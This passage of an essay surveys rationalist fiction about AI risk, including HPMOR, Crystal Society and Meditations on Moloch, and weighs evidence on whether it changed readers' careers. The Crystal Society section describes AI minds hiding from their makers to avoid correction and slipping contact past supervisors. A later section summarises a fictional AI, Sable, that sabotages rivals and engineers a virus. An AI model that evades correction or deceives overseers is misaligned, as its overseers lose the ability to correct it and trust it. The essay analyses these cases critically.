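Critics in the same discussion said that this was relativism under another name, because Yudkowsky had picked out his standard by looking at human minds and a Babyeater could pick out a different one by looking at Babyeater minds. He replied that the reason to save children is that they should live and be happy, and that this reason does not refer to humans. Humans find the reason compelling, but he argued that this is not what makes it good, and that eating babies would still be wrong if everyone came to want to do it.

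Yudkowsky's reply distinguishes his view from ordinary relativism, but the view is harder to defend when applied to humans, as another participant showed by replacing the Babyeaters with Spaniards. If Spaniards put more weight on family duty, it would be absurd to say that they are talking about something other than morality. A defender of slavery could dismiss abolitionists in the same way. Yudkowsky therefore needs humans to share a standard that Babyeaters lack, and how far they share one is a factual question that he could not settle by definition. The dispute makes little difference to the plot, because both sides accept that no argument would persuade a Babyeater to stop.

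The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the Babyeaters in a January 2024 essay on what he calls "deep atheism", a mistrust of God, nature and intelligence itself. He read them as Yudkowsky's version of the problem of evil, in which the suffering of children counts against a benevolent creator. He also checked the paper behind Yudkowsky's example of selection leading to cannibalism, which reports an experiment on beetles, and did not see that result in it. Carlsmith shares some of the mistrust but thinks that people need evidence about each thing they might trust, because constant vigilance has its own drawbacks. By that standard, the Babyeaters make a civilised species with horrifying values imaginable but are not evidence of how likely one is.

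### Luthor's arithmetic

*The Metropolitan Man* (2014), Alexander Wales's version of Superman, is mainly about how much to do to prevent an unlikely catastrophe. It is set in 1934 in Metropolis, where Superman has just appeared and spends his time rescuing people. Lex Luthor wants him dead because no one could stop Superman if he lost his temper, went mad or changed his mind about humanity, and no one knows how an alien mind works.

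About two billion people were alive at the time. If there is one chance in a thousand that Superman will eventually kill them all, the expected death toll is two million. Suppose he saves 20 people a day for 30 years, or 219,000 people. On these invented figures, Luthor is right as long as the chance of catastrophe is above about one in 9,000. Counting future generations would strengthen his case.

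The same method can be applied to Luthor's own plan, since an attempt on Superman's life might fail and give him a reason to fear people. If one attempt in ten fails, and one failure in twenty makes him an enemy of humanity, the attempt carries a risk of one in 200, five times the danger it was meant to remove. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so the decision depends largely on the guesses of Luthor, who answers to no one. Wales makes Luthor hard to trust by having him deceive and kill innocent people, while Lois Lane's chapters show a Superman who is trying hard to do right.

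Luthor's argument about Superman also applies to AI, in that good behaviour so far is poor evidence about a mind that could become unstoppable, whoever made it. But Superman already exists and killing him would be murder, whereas engineers can decline to build a dangerous machine without killing anybody.

### Several minds in one robot

In Max Harms's *Crystal Society* (2016), scientists build a robot called Socrates around a crystal computer that no human could have made. Socrates has several minds, although the scientists think they have given it a single consciousness. The narrator, Face, wants to understand people and win their adoration. Wiki wants knowledge, Safety wants to protect the robot, Growth wants more power and skill, Vista wants to observe, and Dream wants to be creative.

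The minds share one body and use a currency called strength to settle who controls it. A mind that helps another receives strength in gratitude. It can spend this to buy favours, to act without consulting the rest, or to force another mind into temporary sleep. Suppose Face has 30 units and wants to talk to a visitor, while Safety would rather keep quiet. Face might spend 20 to get its way, then earn back 8 from Wiki because the visitor turns out to know something interesting. Face would have 18 left and less say in the next dispute. This gives each mind a reason to look for plans that suit the others.

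It gives none of them a reason to look for plans that suit the scientists, who have no strength to spend. The minds also agree most readily on the wrong things. Each has the same reason as the library optimizer to avoid correction, so they all hide from their makers that there is more than one of them. Face is no exception. Its goal sounds friendly, but an AI can win people's adoration without doing them any good. The peace among the minds is also insecure. A page of quotations from Harms includes a passage from the sequel, *Crystal Mentality*, in which one of the minds considers using Wiki's naivety as a weapon against siblings that have become more powerful.

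An early Goodreads reviewer liked the minds' politics but thought the robot contacted the outside world too easily, using a method its supervisors should have noticed. This is a fault by the standards of rational fiction.

Harms has worked on alignment at MIRI since 2017, mainly on corrigibility. In an interview with him, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours described this as making an AI follow instructions and accept modification willingly, to the exclusion of practically every other goal. Unlike the minds in Socrates, a corrigible AI would have no other goal to protect from correction. Harms said in the interview that even if developers could give an AI exactly the goal they chose, philosophers have not worked out what that goal should be. Corrigibility would let people put off that choice and change their minds later. It would not protect them from whoever gives the instructions, and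 Harms's later novel *Red Heart* is about an AI built in a secret Chinese government project.

### Competition that nobody wants

The minds in Socrates can make and enforce deals, but "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) is about competitors who can't. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, named the essay after the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. One of its examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each one's waste costs every farm a dollar a month, so they all earn nothing. If every farm runs a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700. If one owner then turns his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699, which gives them a reason to do the same. They can all end up earning nothing again, although every owner would prefer that they had all kept their filters on.

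Alexander thought that competition could wear away art, leisure and love, because anyone who gives them up gets ahead. He proposed a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to stop the competition. The story of Prime Intellect may give readers reason to doubt that solution.

In Scott Alexander's comic novel *Unsong*, which he began posting at the end of 2015, companies own the secret names of God and pay workers to chant syllables in search of more. The hero discovers a name that gives a computer a soul and hopes to use the computer to find more names. His plan works as a parody of a seed AI.

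"The Goddess of Everything Else" (2015) is a fable that gives a more hopeful answer than the essay. The Goddess of Cancer has ordered living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. The Goddess of Everything Else cannot cancel the order, so she works within it. She shows single cells that they will conquer more by joining into bodies, and later leads animals into communities and people into larger societies. The new groups still fight each other, but each round leaves more room for beauty and affection, until people's descendants are free of the original command and spread among the stars.

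The fable has some basis in history, since bodies and cities do exist. But cells cooperated because they needed one another. An AI that could do everything people do at lower cost would not need people in that way, and its owners might be no more able to stop competing than the fish farmers were.

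## Who read the stories, and the evidence that they changed minds

Most of what we know about the readers of these stories concerns *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), which Yudkowsky posted between February 2010 and March 2015. According to Fanlore's page on the story, it runs to 660,000 words in 122 chapters, and parts of it exist in fifteen languages.

In this version an Oxford professor brings Harry up and teaches him science, and Harry names his methods as he uses them. He makes a "Fermi calculation", a rough mental estimate, of the gold in his vault. He explains the fundamental attribution error, the habit of blaming people's character for behaviour that their situation would explain. He notices that wizards always exchange 17 silver coins for one gold coin, whatever the metals cost elsewhere. Suppose the coins weigh the same, gold outside is worth 50 times as much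 as silver, and the wizards' bank charges 5% to turn silver into coins. Harry could sell one gold coin for 50 coins' worth of silver, pay the fee, and exchange the remaining 47.5 for almost 2.8 gold coins.

AI plays almost no part in the plot, but many readers saw it in the story. Before the novel was finished, one reader argued on LessWrong that Harry represented a self-improving AI and would have to destroy the world, because Yudkowsky thought any AI without provable constraints would eventually do so. Another replied that Yudkowsky would never portray an AI as a clever child who slowly learns morality from his friends. On this view, Harry could at most represent the AI's creator.

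The ending gave both sides more evidence. A prophecy suggests that Harry will tear apart the stars, so Voldemort makes him swear a magically binding vow to take no chance of destroying the world. Harry may set the vow aside only if he believes that keeping it would end the world, and only if his friend Hermione agrees. The vow looks much like a safety rule for a powerful mind, with a trusted human as the check. Voldemort then prepares to kill him. Yudkowsky paused the story there and gave readers 60 hours to find a way out. Some compared Harry to an AI in a box, which can only talk to its guards. The comparison is only partly right, because Harry does keep Voldemort talking but escapes by using magic to make threads of carbon too thin to see.

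One reader clearly remembered Yudkowsky saying that nothing in the novel was an allegory for AI, but could not find the statement. In *HPMOR* (2025), Gretta interviewed him about the book's hidden background. He explained that magic in its world is so destructive that wizards have repeatedly limited it, and that each limit has eventually leaked. He did not connect this with AI. But the novel certainly borrows at least one term from his work on AI. The inscription on its magic mirror, read backwards, promises to show "your coherent extrapolated volition", his name for what he once proposed a Friendly AI should aim at.

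Yudkowsky (2015) also used *Author's Note 119* to recruit readers, telling them that MIRI was looking for an executive and for mathematicians to work on "value alignment". He asked them in the same note to nominate the novel for a Hugo award.

### What hostile readers object to

In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the pseudonymous su3su2u1 gave the book one and a half stars out of five. The reviewer, who had taught undergraduates, complained that most of the science is wrong. When Professor McGonagall turns into a cat, Harry protests that this violates conservation of energy, which would destroy "unitarity" and allow signals faster than light. But unitarity, roughly the rule that probabilities must add up to one, can hold without conservation of energy, which follows from the laws of physics being the same at all times. Harry had also just watched McGonagall break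 the same law by levitating his father, and had found it anticlimactic.

The complaint about method is more serious, because the novel is meant to teach. su3su2u1 objected that Harry mostly looks at things, thinks hard and knows the answer, and that readers can't tell which of his conclusions to trust. His instincts about what is likely come from a world without magic, so they should often fail him at Hogwarts, but they seldom do. The reviewer also disliked that intelligence is the only quality that counts in the story, and that Ron is useless for lacking it.

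Yudkowsky has supplied a good example for the critics. In one chapter, Harry theorizes that ancient wizards programmed magic to respond to spoken words, then slumps over the breakfast table. Yudkowsky told Gretta that Harry slumps because he has just seen the flaw: the ancients could not have chosen phrases that nobody would use for thousands of years. Many readers, including Gretta, missed that Harry was giving up the theory and thought it still stood.

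### What readers and surveys report

Emmett Shear is a well-known reader, but he is rather weak evidence that the stories changed minds. When OpenAI's board made him interim chief executive in November 2023, 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* reported that a player named Emmett Shear falls off a broomstick near the end of the novel. Shear had called the cameo a birthday gift and said that he reread the book in 2022. He accepted the logic of Yudkowsky's argument about AI and put the chance of doom at between 5% and 50%, but he could have got those views from Yudkowsky's essays.

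Alex Turner, who was finishing a doctorate on reducing extinction risk from AI, gave a fuller account. He told computer science students at his old college, Grinnell, that the novel had let him see through the eyes of someone who cared about the whole world and acted on it. Eight people came to the talk, and none asked about the novel. The book also made him want to be more scholarly. He asked only for science books for Christmas in 2017, then bought and read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk. In 2014 he had rolled his eyes at a headline about Elon Musk's fear of AI, but he changed his mind in 2018 after looking for the best arguments on each side. So his opinion changed because of the arguments, though the novel had changed his goals and reading. When asked how much of this he owed to the novel, he said he did not know what would have happened if he had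 read it a year earlier or later.

The boldest claim comes from Scott Alexander's *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He wrote that he still meets MIT students who publicly credit an adviser for their move into AI safety, but "later in private they admit it was the fanfic". He guessed that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel had brought him a few billion dollars' worth of free labour. Alexander's account is more credible because he originally doubted that writing the novel was a good use of Yudkowsky's time. Still, he is a famous blogger in the same community, and students influenced by the novel have more reason to tell him so than to tell a stranger. If students are embarrassed about its influence, surveys that record names may also miss some of them.

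In LessWrong's 2012 survey, 242 of the 1,045 respondents who stated their politics, or 23%, had found the site through the novel. A member compared these recruits with everyone else and posted his code. As printed, the code assigns both groups to the same variable, so every test compares one group with itself. That would give a difference of exactly zero, but his output shows average ages of 24.5 and 28.7. He explained that a search-and-replace had garbled the variable names, so the results probably stand.

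The recruits were more often students (52% against 37%) and reported about the same IQ. On four questions that test for common reasoning errors, they got 64% right, while other newcomers got 66% and people who had followed Yudkowsky since Overcoming Bias got 74%. The two-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even if the novel taught its readers to reason, they did no better on these questions than people who had come to the site some other way. None of these figures concerns AI, and readers who gave up on the novel early were unlikely to be on LessWrong to answer.

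In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy surveyed people who did or might do "longtermist" work, which aims to protect humanity's long-run future and includes much of AI safety. An analyst read 217 people's accounts of how they first came across these ideas or those of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. If a friend had casually recommended HPMOR and the respondent then read all of it and moved on to LessWrong, the analyst credited the novel rather than the friend. The analyst acknowledged that this distinction might be inconsistent. The novel's share of the credit was somewhat larger than in a broader survey of effective altruists. Half the respondents were 20 or younger when they first encountered the ideas.

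Open Phil chose respondents for their "high expected positive impact", so the survey covers people who had already impressed the funder's advisers and leaves out readers who enjoyed the novel but went into unrelated careers. The answers were also not anonymous to Open Phil, which funds many of the organisations involved. When respondents rated 34 organisations, works and meeting places for their effect on them, none received more than 10% of the total credit. A person's first contact with these ideas may therefore not be the main reason for what they did later.

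404 Media also reported that 5% of people who had learned about effective altruism from books first encountered it in HPMOR.

### Free copies for olympiad winners

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports effective altruist projects, granted $28,000 for printed copies of the novel to give to winners of mathematics olympiads, enough for about 650 at $43 each. The grant's supporters said that a substantial number of the movement's top people had joined through it.

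One critic called this a feeling dressed up as an argument, objecting that books about effective altruism cost less, a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free, and mathematics champions hardly needed lessons in reasoning. The fund's defenders replied that the olympiad organisers had read HPMOR and were glad to hand it out, but would probably have refused anything that looked like recruitment. The defenders also thought that winning a mathematics contest does not teach anyone to judge which problems matter. These are decent reasons to expect some benefit, but they don't show that $28,000 would have achieved less elsewhere. Alexander later declined to fund copies for students in Bangalore, partly because he remembered how angry people had been the last time.

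A separate Russian project used crowdfunding and the organisers' own money to print about 21,000 three-volume copies of HPMOR. Most of the copies distributed went to people who had backed the project. From December 2022 the project also sent copies to about 1,500 olympiad winners who asked for one, including more than 60 medallists from the international contests in mathematics and informatics. One organiser said nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety had come to it through the novel. When he asked for help contacting the winners, one international medallist replied that reading HPMOR ten years earlier was part of the reason they had gone into AI safety. Another saw no value in giving the book to potential researchers.

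The organisers posted results in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* (2026), with a page of statistics that they had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prepare. More than half of those who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10, but everyone in the pool had requested a copy, and some had already read the novel. The ratings also don't show what readers did next. The organisers had 5,500 copies left and were asking for ideas.

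There is less evidence that the other stories influenced readers. Slashdot reviewed *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 2003, Peter Watts recommended *Three Worlds Collide* to his own readers, and in 2024 the YouTube channel Rational Animations made a film of *That Alien Message*. Page views and star ratings show that people looked at these works and often liked them, but not that the works changed their minds. Max Harms, who wrote *Crystal Society*, moved into alignment research, but his career isn't evidence of how the book affected its readers.

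### Persuasion or self-selection

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 teenagers who read HPMOR later work on AI safety. Suppose another 1,000 are just as fond of science, science fiction and arguing online but never come across the novel, and 40 of them end up in AI safety anyway, through LessWrong, *Superintelligence* or a friend. The novel then made a difference to about ten people, yet all 50 readers could truthfully say that it was how they got started. Every result so far would look much the same whether the novel had made a difference to ten of them or 45.

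Finding out whether the novel changes careers requires a comparison group that hasn't been sent it. The Russian organisers could create one by sending the novel to a randomly chosen half of a new list of olympiad winners and making the rest wait a few years. If 2% would go into AI safety without the novel and 3% with it, the organisers would need about 3,800 students in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They have enough books, but 7,600 olympiad winners would be hard to find, and anyone in the waiting half could read the novel free online. Asking both halves a year later how seriously they take the risk from AI would require fewer students, because opinions change more often than careers.

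Admirers and opponents both have reasons to rate the novel's influence highly. For admirers, it proves that a strange project worked. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile history of the rationalists, has a section called "The gospel according to Harry Potter", which implies that the novel won converts.

### Whether a story should change anyone's mind

Yudkowsky himself warned against learning about the future from stories. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that people kept starting discussions of AI from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if those films were past cases. He argued that authors invent events to suit the story, so the events carry no information about what is likely. He added that stories can't express uncertainty, since an author can't give a hero a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability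 and an iron crowbar with 20%.

The warning also applies to his own side's fiction. If a plot needs ten events in sequence, and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. In the story all ten happen, and readers may remember them as the natural course of events.

A story can still serve as a counterexample. Anyone who believes that a machine forbidden to harm people must be safe has to find an answer to Prime Intellect, even though Williams made the machine up. The novel shows that the rule permits a catastrophe, but not that one is probable. Turner's case suggests another defence of fiction, which is that a book can make someone care about the future without being evidence for anything. He then looked for the evidence, as every reader would need to.

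Lee Konstantinou, a novelist who teaches English at the University of Maryland, was similarly suspicious of Yudkowsky's nonfiction in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Part of that book is a story about an AI called Sable that gathers money, sabotages its rivals and engineers a virus. Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the ending is a prediction. Konstantinou thought that Yudkowsky's "fan fictions" had become society's "operating system", because the heads of AI companies now justify their work in terms Yudkowsky helped to popularise.

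The influence of Yudkowsky's fiction is hard to separate from that of his talks and personal contacts. Konstantinou reports that Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, began to take superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk. Yudkowsky also introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at a party, and Thiel put in $2.25 million. The talk and the introduction may have mattered more than Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

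Konstantinou also disputes the argument for the risk itself. He says that Yudkowsky and Soares start from an AI that seeks some power and slide to one that seeks as much as possible, modelled on a greedy Silicon Valley billionaire. His example is that wanting to cross the street doesn't compel him to conquer the city, even if that would make crossing slightly easier. A defender of the book can answer that conquest would be far more trouble than it was worth to him. For a machine that could take the city with little effort, and whose only goal was to be as certain as possible of crossing, the small gain might be enough. The disagreement is about whether real AIs will have goals like that, and calling the idea fan fiction doesn't help to decide it.

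He does not dismiss the danger either. He fears that alignment will succeed and that very powerful AI will serve a handful of executives, investors and military leaders. He would like everyone else to start imagining futures too.

### Language models as readers

The novel has also reached language models, which Yudkowsky probably did not have in mind in 2010. In September 2022 Alexander described how Janus, a pseudonymous experimenter, had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write an imitation chapter of HPMOR. In it, Professor Quirrell lectures on "Dittomancy", the art of making magical books that contain endless possible worlds. Alexander had seen no other story whose characters came so close to working out that they were inside GPT-3.

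Fiction can affect how a model behaves, although imitating a story is very different from acting on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes several kinds of training that researchers at Anthropic tried on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' results on the test but not on separate audits.

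The experiment does not show that tales like Williams's and Iceman's taught models to behave badly. The researchers deliberately added stories about good behaviour, whereas the older fiction is a tiny part of a model's training data. In a training set of ten trillion words, one copy of HPMOR would make up about one word in every 15 million. Many of the stories also come with long arguments about what went wrong, and a model may learn as much from those. Developers could measure the effect by training two models on the same text, but leaving the stories and the discussion of them out of one. They could then be sure that the comparison model had not been exposed to the stories, which would be hard to ensure in a study of teenagers.
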